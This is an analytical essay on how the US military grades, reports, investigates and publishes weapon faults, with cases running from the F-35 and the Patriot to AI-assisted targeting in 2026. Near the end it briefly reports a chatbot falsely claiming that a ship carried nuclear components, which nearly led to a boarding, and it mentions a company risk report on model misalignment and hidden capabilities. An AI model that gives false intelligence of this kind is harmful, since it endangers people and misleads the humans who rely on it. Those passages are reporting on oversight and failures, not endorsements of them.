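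The grade can depend on whether users have a workaround, a way to avoid the harm without repairing the fault. A fault that damages an essential capability belongs in Category 1 if nobody knows an acceptable workaround, but can move to Category 2 if someone finds one. This is often sensible, since a pilot with a second working display can manage without the first. But a workaround may be much less effective in practice than officials expect. They could regrade the drone's false alerts because operators can check each one by eye, even if a busy operator never has time to do so.

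The testers propose an initial priority. The programme manager or an independent test agency then organises the formal decision with members of the test team and the command that will use the system. A manager responsible for the schedule may therefore strongly influence how urgent a fault appears.

### The F-35 regradings

The F-35 programme's definition of Category 1 also includes faults that stop the production line or prevent the jet from performing its missions well enough, according to Defense News' *Five F-35 issues have been downgraded, but they remain unsolved* (2020). In 2018, near the end of its main development phase, the programme had many such faults.

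The F-35 Deficiency Review Board moved 19 faults from Category 1 to Category 2 on 4 June 2018, according to meeting minutes described in POGO's *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to Complete Development*. The programme had no plan to correct ten of them. One of the 19 was that a transponder did not automatically send an emergency signal when a pilot ejected. Hours could pass before anyone knew that the pilot was down, according to *Watchdog Slams F-35 Program for Taking Shortcuts That Could Harm Troops* (2018).

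POGO's *Pentagon Sweeps Potentially Fatal F-35 Design Flaws Under the Rug* accused officials of altering paperwork instead of repairing the aircraft, and suggested they were probably trying not to miss another deadline. It also urged Congress to withhold additional money until the programme corrected the faults.

Joe DellaVedova, a spokesman for the programme office, replied that the board met regularly and followed an "established, disciplined and transparent process". He said the board assessed the grades against data from the current fleet and that the military users approved the results.

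Lowering a fault's grade without repairing it can be proper, since experience may show that the fault is less dangerous than testers feared. The ten faults without a repair plan are the strongest part of POGO's case. Leaving them in the aircraft meant accepting the risk, at least temporarily, and a change of category is a poor way to record that decision. DellaVedova's defence of the process does not explain why the missing emergency signal was no longer a Category 1 problem. In the month of the meeting, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) concluded that the programme still needed to resolve deficiencies found in testing.

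Regrading also makes totals hard to interpret. The programme had 111 open Category 1 deficiencies in January 2018, according to a GAO count that POGO cited. DOT&E's report on that year listed 15, according to FlightGlobal's *DOT&E delivers another scathing report on F-35*. The June meeting accounts for only about a fifth of the difference, and the totals do not show how much of the rest came from repairs.

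Downgraded faults are easier to distinguish from closed ones in the figures for the next two years. Defense News reported 13 Category 1 deficiencies in June 2019 and seven in April 2020. By then the programme had downgraded five of the 13 after stopgap fixes, three were still open, and it had presumably closed the other five. It had also added four new ones, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon has cut the number of serious F-35 technical flaws in half* (2020). If the five downgraded faults had stayed in Category 1, the total would have been 12, only one fewer than in June 2019.

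### Repair, retest and closure

When the programme office receives a report from Edwards, it decides whether the fault needs an investigation. If it declines and the testers disagree, the dispute goes to the next level of management. The contractor normally investigates the fault and proposes a repair, which the programme office evaluates. The office must update the testers every 30 days.

| Step | Who decides | Part played by others |
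|---|---|---|
| Turn a watch item into a report, or close it | Board of government testers | Contractor may attend but has no say |
| Release the report | Director of the test team | Testers can record an objection |
| Open an investigation | Programme office | Testers can take a refusal to a higher level |
| Propose a repair | Contractor | Programme office evaluates it |
| Set the final priority | Programme manager or independent test agency, with testers and users | Test team proposes the initial priority |
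| Close the report | Review board convened by the buying organisation | Testers and users are members |

The base's rules set no voting procedure for the final review board. The board can close a report as "closed and verified" when tests have confirmed the repair, or as "acceptable risk" when officials decide to accept the fault. It can also close a report for administrative reasons or because the report asked for an enhancement. A fall in the number of open reports therefore does not show how many faults engineers have repaired. In an appendix to their technical report, test teams must list any anomaly reports still open when testing ends.

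After an operational test, a Navy programme manager can ask for a special retest to verify repairs. The testers write a plan that states how they will judge the repairs, then classify each fault as corrected, substantially mitigated or not corrected. The "substantially mitigated" label shows that a repair was partial, which simply moving the fault from Category 1 to Category 2 would not.

For programmes that DOT&E oversees, this narrow retest can change the answer to one of the main test questions from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, but not the other way round. A manager who wants a better overall result presumably needs a fuller test.

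### Accidents and protected testimony

If a serious fault at Edwards concerns safety, the local safety office takes over the report. The armed forces also sort accidents into classes by injury and cost. Class A, the most serious, includes fatal accidents. An older edition of the Arkansas National Guard's *AGAR Use and Preparation Guide* also puts Army accidents with at least $2 million of property damage in this class. The dollar amounts change over time. The 2010 revision of the Department of the Army's *Army Accident Investigations and Reporting* (2009) updated them and introduced a separate report form for unmanned aircraft.

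Sorting accidents by cost helps commanders decide where to send investigators, but it can understate how serious a software fault is. If a fault makes a cheap drone crash in an empty field, the accident may fall into a low class even though every other drone in the fleet has the same fault.

After a serious accident, the American services usually hold two investigations. Safety investigators look for the cause in order to prevent another accident. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service may not use statements given under that promise to punish anyone. Legal investigators collect evidence for disciplinary action, claims and a public account. They can use the wreckage and flight data but have to interview the witnesses themselves.

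The argument for protecting witness statements is that frightened witnesses leave things out. A drone operator who had stopped reading the alerts might admit this to a safety investigator, but not to someone who could end their career. If the operator kept quiet, engineers might spend months on the recogniser when the problem was the number of alerts. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that freedom-of-information law did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements from a safety investigation. An injured Air Force pilot had sued the makers of his ejection equipment, and the companies wanted the statements.

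The services also keep the safety investigators' analysis largely confidential, so families, courts and outside engineers may never see the fullest explanation of an accident. The legal report, based on weaker testimony, may reach a different conclusion. Secrecy can also protect an organisation that ignored earlier warnings. The case for protecting what a witness said in confidence is much stronger than the case for hiding a mechanical cause or a safety recommendation, which officials can often describe without identifying anyone.

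### What AI makes harder

Some software called AI follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. DoD's guidebook treats this as ordinary software, and engineers can often trace an error to a particular rule. A fault in a machine-learning model may have no such location, so good records are more important because engineers may have to work out the cause from many separate errors.

The watch-item system works best when a fault happens again. Suppose the recogniser mistakes a tractor for a launcher on one flight in 200. If the team flies 20 more times, it has less than a 10% chance of seeing the mistake again, and it would need about 600 flights for a 95% chance. A board that closed the item after 20 clean flights would usually do so while the fault remained. Edwards allows testers to report a potential failure, so they could file a report after the first event and add later cases to it.

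An image recogniser will normally give the same answer when given exactly the same image with the same software and settings. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so engineers may also need the settings that controlled the randomness to reproduce an answer. For both, engineers need records of the input, the model version and the output. But a small drone may store only compressed video, or overwrite its data before it lands.

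The sample report in the Edwards rules has fields for the part number, manufacturer and operating time at failure, but no specific field for the software version. The tester can put the version in the general description, but may forget. DOT&E plans to work with companies and programmes to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems, which should help if the government can get the data.

Missing data also make it easier to blame the operator. If the manual tells operators to check every alert and an operator fails to catch a false one, a scoring board may attribute the failure to the operator and exclude it, even though nobody may be able to check 100 alerts an hour. Edwards lists human factors and difficulty of operation among the reasons to open a watch item, so testers can report the workload itself as a fault. They will have a much stronger case if the log records how many alerts the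 operator received and how long each one stayed on the screen.

Faults are harder to investigate when a commercial supplier owns the model. The Air Force expects a contractor to investigate the fault, but the company that built the drone may have bought the recogniser from another firm and have no access to its training data. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may have replaced it before the investigation begins. A contract could require the supplier to keep an unchanged copy of each version, much as Edwards keeps a faulty hose in a separate store.

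A closed report may not stay closed, because retraining the model can bring back errors that engineers had corrected. Suppose the programme has closed 40 reports about the recogniser, and each old fault has an independent 2% chance of returning when the contractor retrains the model. The chance that at least one returns is about 55%. Testers therefore need to keep the images from every closed report and run them again on each new version, and the review board should reopen any report whose fault has returned.

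## Why have warnings failed to reach the people who needed them?

Two of the best-documented cases of warnings that failed to prevent deaths involve the Patriot air-defence system. In February 1991 the US Army knew that the Patriot became less accurate the longer it ran, and had already corrected the software, but 28 American soldiers died the day before the correction reached Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The software office and the crews each had only half of the information needed for a useful warning. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Training exercises had often shown that the equipment for identifying such aircraft worked badly, but the services had not fixed it. The published inquiries do not describe anyone hiding the faults in either case.

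Unlike the reconnaissance drone's recogniser, the Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. But Patriot crews, like the drone's operators, had to decide quickly whether to believe a label on a screen.

### A clock error at Dhahran

A Patriot battery tracks a missile by predicting where it will be next. After the radar first detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to calculate where it should appear if it is a Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq was firing. This small region of the sky is called the range gate. The system ignores everything outside the gate. If the object appears inside, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire.

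The prediction depends on an accurate time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to this conversion. Binary cannot represent one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot represent one third, so the computer cut off the digits that did not fit in its 24-bit registers.

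This made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error after that time was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move from the centre of the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
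|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the gate had shifted by 50%, and the Patriot could no longer track a Scud.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War it stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles about two and a half times as fast as those aircraft. The gate's shift grows with both the target's speed and the running time, so the same flaw would have been hard to see in the conditions the designers expected. Against an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound, eight hours of running would have moved the gate by only about 22 metres.

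On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received data from Israel, which also used the system. The data showed a 20% shift after eight hours of operation. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

However, they did not use the data to work out when the Patriot would stop being able to track Scuds. The shift was proportional to time, so an engineer could have calculated on the day the data arrived that a 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift after 20 hours.

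On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said that a software change was on its way. Officials did not define "very long" because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Crews could not tell from the message whether 10 hours was too long, or 100.

By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours, so it must have last restarted no later than the day the office sent the message. When a Scud approached, the battery did not engage it, and the missile hit an Army barracks. The new software arrived the next day. Army officials explained that arranging air and ground transport during a war had taken time.

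The crew could have removed the error without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. One restart in the previous 20 hours would probably have kept the Scud inside the gate, though a Patriot fired at it could still have missed. Restarting every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time, whereas installing the new software took at least an hour or two. The office could have told crews to restart regularly almost as soon as it understood the Israeli data.

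The technical explanation is very well supported. GAO examined the code, checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations, and discussed the facts with officials, who generally agreed. The account of what officials had assumed about running times comes from the officials themselves, who gave it after the deaths.

American commanders might have discovered the Patriot's fault themselves, but the system had no built-in data recorder, and they had decided against portable ones for fear that they could cause an unexpected shutdown. The worry was reasonable in a war, but the decision left them with little detailed data on how their own batteries performed. Israeli commanders used recorders and gave the U.S. Army the data that exposed the fault.

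### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, the British Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It appeared on a Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic challenge to the aircraft, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

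The challenge is part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which ground equipment sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, concludes that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which made the mistake more likely.

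The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for flying home with a broken IFF, but the airmen could not follow it because they did not know theirs was broken.

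The Patriot's computer also used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many missile types available worldwide, not on those Iraq was thought to have, and the Tornado's normal descent matched them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms.

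The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the track as friendly. The British board thought this isolation might also have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes.

The American account focused more on the aircraft. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired within the rules, and its officials blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were too weak. It listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and how the Army used it.

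FlightGlobal (2004) reported that three days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The first shootdown was itself a warning, but whatever commanders changed in the 11 days after it did not prevent the second. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who remembered a representative of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, running through a door and shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that warnings about the display sometimes had to be delivered in person.

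The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war. The board called this "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown the same thing. It was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix, and its public summary gives no explanation. One possible reason is that Mode 4 had to work between Army batteries and the aircraft of other services and countries, so no single programme office was responsible for the whole problem. Another may be that misidentifying an aircraft in an exercise harms no one, which makes a fix seem less urgent.

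The published findings do not show whether anyone knew before the war that the missile criteria were too broad. The board's full report is classified.

Even a very rare error was likely to cause deaths in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. If one observation in a million led to a shootdown, three million observations would lead to three shootdowns on average. An operational test with a few hundred friendly flights would almost certainly miss an error that rare. The less serious identification failures in exercises were therefore probably the best warning available.

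The Army had some reason to train crews to trust the system. The Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. A crew that hesitated too long could have let a missile through. But the Army had prepared its crews for heavy missile attacks, and in this war friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. More control alone would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had no independent information with which to question the system's label.

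### Five ways a warning can fail

| Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices the fault | The Tornado's cockpit gave no warning of the IFF failure. American Patriot units in 1991 had no data recorders. |
| People do not believe that the warning applies to them | Army officials thought that only the Israelis ran the Patriot for eight hours at a time. |
| Nobody passes the information on | The battery in Kuwait did not receive the Mode 1 codes or a full picture of the airspace. |
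| The warning contains no usable instructions | The message of 21 February 1991 mentioned "very long run times" but gave no number of hours. |
| The repair comes too late | The corrected software reached Dhahran a day after the attack. Mode 4 was still unreliable in 2003, after many poor results in exercises. |

A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another. Better recorders would have revealed the clock error sooner, but someone would still have had to tell crews when to restart. Faster software delivery would have saved Alpha Battery but could not have helped with Mode 4, because nobody had produced a repair to deliver.

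The history of Mode 4 resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes how engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters because previous flights had survived it. People made a similar argument about the Nimrod, which had flown for 30 years. Each exercise in which IFF failed and nobody died could have made the failure seem more normal. This reading is plausible, but the public record does not show how the people in charge of Mode 4 reasoned.

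Dhahran better fits another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", in which specialisation and divided responsibilities can keep people ignorant even when nobody intends to hide anything. The office in Alabama knew that the error grew with time but not how long each battery had been running, while Alpha Battery's crew knew how long they had been running but not that this increased the error.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees often keep quiet about problems because they expect that speaking up will be useless or get them into trouble. The Patriot cases provide little evidence of this, since the Israelis reported what they found and the poor results of Mode 4 were known. But inquiries are bad at detecting silence, because a warning that nobody gave leaves no record. The Nimrod inspectors did speak up in 1998, but defence staff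 dismissed them with contempt, which could easily have taught others not to bother.

These judgements all benefit from hindsight. The Patriot office changed the software six times during the conflict and was presumably dealing with many other reports and requests. If it had sent crews a message about every possible flaw, they might have stopped reading the messages, as the drone's operators did with its alerts. A short instruction that states a limit and an action helps partly because crews don't have to judge how serious the flaw is.

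### What inquiries have established about AI in 2025 and 2026

No official inquiry appears to have published a finding in 2025 or 2026 that AI caused or contributed to a mistaken military strike or accident. The most important open case is the bombing of a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

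The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help select targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though officials have told several news organisations that the United States carried it out.

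In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. This finding concerns the people responsible for the attack and does not settle whether Maven made a mistake or whether its users relied on it too much.

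Everything else about AI's part comes from the press and from people who mostly spoke anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials later gave Bloomberg a fuller account of the unreleased investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). They said some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It was unclear why they expected this.

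According to the same account, American databases still listed the site as a military facility, although satellite images suggest that the school was fully separate from the neighbouring base by 2017. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. If this is right, it is a clear example of a warning that nobody passed on.

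Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the target before the missile launch. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checks.

Palantir denied any evidence of a fault in its software and said it was not responsible for the underlying data. The company has a commercial interest in saying this, and the officials may have had reasons to blame a contractor or another headquarters. But by the officials' own account, the false record existed before Maven processed it, so the same mistake could have happened without AI. Maven may have mattered mainly because it cut work on the target list from hours to minutes and led some users to believe wrongly that it had checked the data.

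After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that human review may have missed some of the errors these functions are meant to find. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already, but that does not show how many they miss.

Reports also disagree about what the AI did. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An investigation with access to the records could presumably resolve the disagreement.

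Nine months is not unusually long for such an inquiry. GAO published its report on Dhahran almost a year after the attack, and the British and American findings on the Tornado took about 14 months. But the television station KEYT reported that the Minab investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. An official told the station that the further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months. Other units that use Maven may not have learned officially what went wrong, unless the Pentagon has told them privately.

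Torpey also describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot used by a special operations analyst falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. This too comes from a press account rather than an inquiry.

Investigators may often be unable to determine whether AI played a part. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the forces had used AI in particular airstrikes. The lack of official findings is therefore poor evidence that AI has caused few mistakes. Larry Lewis, an analyst who briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot's performance in Iraq, told O'Connor that the biggest risk came from failing to check a decision afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine made it. GAO could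 make such a check for Dhahran because it had the Patriot's code and knew how long the battery had been running.

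## Who gets to see the results?

Senior American officials and the defence committees of Congress can read far more of the test results than the soldiers who use the equipment or the public that pays for it. Some of this secrecy protects troops, because an enemy can exploit a weakness it reads about. But secrecy can also hide failures from people deciding whether to buy a weapon. In 2025 the public learned of problems with the Navy's drone boats and the Army's new command software through leaks and the press.

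### What each audience receives

| Audience | What it usually receives | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Manuals, training and warnings about known faults | The full test report and the reasons for a warning |
| Programme office | Test reports, deficiency reports and much of the raw data | Data that the contractor keeps |
| Secretary of Defense | DOT&E's complete reports | Independent findings on programmes that DOT&E does not oversee |
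| Congress | DOT&E's complete reports and GAO's audits | The same findings, unless a committee asks the services for them |
| Allies | Whatever the United States agrees to release | Findings reserved for Americans |
| The public | GAO's public reports, press releases and news stories | Easy access to DOT&E's annual reports, since July 2026 |

Operators get the shortest version, which is often reasonable. A platoon using the reconnaissance drone needs to know that the recogniser misses tanks under a certain camouflage net, but it does not need 200 pages of statistics. Somebody who has read the full report must therefore write a clear instruction. In 1991 the Patriot office failed to do this when it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant.

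Allies need test results if they buy American weapons, and sometimes if they only operate near them. The crew of the British Tornado in 2003 were in danger from a Patriot battery that Britain did not own. Allies can also share data with the United States, as Israel did when it gave the US Army its Patriot data. DOT&E signed a memorandum of understanding with Japan in March 2024, but such agreements normally let each government decide what it releases.

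Even the Pentagon's office of the under secretary for research and engineering estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80% of what the services are developing in areas such as AI and hypersonic weapons, according to a Washington Times (2026) account of a GAO report. Finding out a project's status often depends on "who you know". The same under secretary oversees the office that writes much of the guidance on testing AI.

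When Congress receives the results also matters. DOT&E's annual reports for fiscal 2021 to 2024 all reached Congress by about the beginning of February. The fiscal 2025 report was late, arriving about six weeks further into the year, on 13 March 2026.

### Classified, controlled and proprietary information

Officials classify information if its release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential for information that could cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Readers need a clearance at the right level and a work-related reason to see the information. The order allows officials to classify the vulnerabilities of military systems, but not to classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials have obeyed this rule, because checking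 would require access to the classified document.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is less sensitive than classified information, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect it. Technical data subject to export controls are one example. Readers need a lawful government purpose but not a clearance. An engineer in another programme office could therefore read a CUI report on the drone, but a journalist normally could not.

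Proprietary limits protect companies. A federal employee who reveals a contractor's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison. For the drone, the secrets might include the recogniser's source code and how the company trained it. Competitors would like this information, but a Navy office considering the same recogniser for a ship might want it too. Even the Army may not have the data if the contract gave the government no right to them.

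All these limits can apply to one test. The distance at which the recogniser fails may be Secret, the flight data may be CUI, and the model's design may be proprietary.

Since fiscal 2021, DOT&E has divided its annual report into a public version and a restricted version, which includes controlled unclassified information (CUI) and can be read by Congress and defence officials. The law also requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report, but that version need not be public, because it can contain CUI.

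A restricted version lets testers give more detail to officials who have no clearance, but it also makes it easy to move an awkward finding out of public view, since nobody has to argue for deleting it altogether. If the public entry on a missile doesn't mention jamming, readers can't tell whether the missile resisted jamming, failed to resist it, or was never tested against it. When DOT&E removed its links to the reports in July 2026, readers lost easy access even to the public version.

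### Does publishing a weakness help the enemy?

Suppose DOT&E published the type of net that hides tanks from the drone. An enemy could buy thousands of these nets within weeks, while the contractor might need months to retrain the recogniser, and the Army would then have to test it again. In the meantime, drone crews would rely on a tool that the enemy knew how to defeat. Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, which the user can change. A target recogniser has no such key, so it is much harder to protect once its weaknesses are known.

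A finding with no technical detail can also help an enemy. DOT&E reported that none of the 158 newest American F-35s was capable of combat at the end of September 2025. A government planning a war could use that information to choose when to start it. Facts that are harmless on their own may also reveal a weakness when an analyst combines them.

But secrecy keeps the same facts from buyers. An ally might order the drone without knowing about the nets, and members of Congress outside the defence committees might vote to pay for 5,000 more. Members who have read a classified finding generally cannot repeat it in a public hearing, so they may struggle to explain to voters why they opposed a popular weapon. Officials responsible for a failure also face less pressure to correct it. The public knows that the F-35 programme downgraded 19 serious faults in one day only because POGO obtained the minutes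 of the meeting.

The case for secrecy weakens once the enemy can discover the fault itself. If American drones keep flying past tanks under one kind of net, the tank crews will notice. From then on, secrecy mainly keeps the information from allies, taxpayers and American soldiers in other units.

Publishing that a weapon failed is usually much less dangerous than publishing how to make it fail. Most enemies would try camouflage against a drone anyway, so they gain little from reading that the drone performs poorly against it. The F-35 figure is a harder case, because the number alone is useful to an enemy. But Congress was paying for more of these jets, and it is hard to see how voters could judge that decision without knowing that the jets could not yet fight.

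### Ways to publish part of a result

One solution is to write several versions of the same finding. For the drone, they might look like this.

| Version | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Classified annex | The type of net, the distance and the angle at which the recogniser misses tanks |
| Restricted report | Some common camouflage defeats the recogniser; the contractor is retraining it for a test in March |
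| Public summary | The drone is not yet effective against an enemy that hides its vehicles |

An enemy can do almost nothing with the public summary, but a taxpayer can learn from it that the drone failed an important part of its test. However, the person who writes the summary can soften the result, for example by writing "Performance varied with conditions", which would also be true of this drone. Congress can compare the versions, and an independent tester can reduce the risk by writing all of them.

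The Pentagon could also delay the release of results. Researchers who find a security flaw in commercial software commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. The same deadline could work for military software that programmers can correct quickly, but a fault that requires new armour or a new radar may take years to fix. The Pentagon could instead publish the details after the repair, but it would still need a maximum delay so that a programme couldn't keep a fault secret by never repairing it.

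Testers can also state whether the missing information matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A similar sentence in each public DOT&E entry would show readers when a verdict depended on evidence they could not see, without revealing any weaknesses.

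### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show its best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Reuters revealed the collision on 20 August, using videos it had obtained and interviews with a dozen people familiar with the programme. Weeks before the collision, the captain of a support boat had been thrown into the water in a separate test.

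The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software that controlled some of the boats. Two people described the pause to Reuters, whose story also appeared in Dawn (2025). The Pentagon did not answer questions about the contract or what caused the accidents. A spokesperson said the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

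That is a fair defence of having accidents in tests, where they do much less harm than in a war, but it does not explain why the Pentagon kept quiet about them. The published account does not make clear whether the boats, the control software or the people supervising them were at fault, and the pause does not prove that L3Harris was responsible. Another buyer of any of these products would want to know what went wrong. The Navy could have published the date, the damage and the general type of fault without telling an enemy how to stop a boat.

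### The Army's NGC2 memorandum

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to combine data from its many separate systems for commanders. Anduril and Palantir are among the companies building it. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memorandum on the security of an early prototype.

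Breaking Defense obtained the memorandum, which described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Stone (2025) reported for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that the memorandum advised treating the system as a "very high risk".

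Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of the press coverage, lists some of the findings. Any authorised user could see all the data, and the system kept no record of what users did. Several applications from other companies had serious vulnerabilities. An intruder might therefore have stayed in the system unnoticed.

According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the service had worked with the developer to reduce the risks. He said the team had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Anduril said the memorandum described an outdated version. Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform.

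These replies are compatible with the memorandum. The prototype could have had serious flaws in early September and fewer in October, and Palantir's platform could have been sound even if other applications were not. The Army's internal check seems to have worked, since it found the flaws while the system was still a prototype. But without a published second assessment, outsiders had to take the Army's and the companies' word that the flaws had been fixed. Investors apparently had doubts, because Palantir's shares fell by more than 7%.

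In December 2025 Congress withheld half of further funding for NGC2 until the Pentagon sent lawmakers a report on the Army's spending plans and showed with "high assurance" that the system was secure, according to The Washington Times. Given the timing, the leak may have influenced Congress, but the committees could also have learned of the problems through official channels.

The project continued to grow, and in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). That August, officials told reporters that security teams scanned new software continuously and reviewed every application before it entered the operational environment (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defences during the previous year. This process is more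 thorough than the one the memorandum described, but the officials did not say how many flaws it had found.

Leaks are a poor way to inform the public. The person who leaks a document chooses when to release it and may have a grudge or a commercial motive. A leak can also give an enemy details that an official summary would leave out. If NGC2 had still lacked activity records in October, foreign hackers would have learned from the news that they could work there unobserved. The Army could have avoided much of this by announcing that an early version had failed a security review and publishing the result of the next review.

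### Outside review of an AI company

Armed forces now buy AI models from companies that decide for themselves what most outsiders may see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a structure similar to an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic wrote a complete version of the report for internal use and a redacted one for the public.

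*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the text or veto its publication but did neither. METR did make minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

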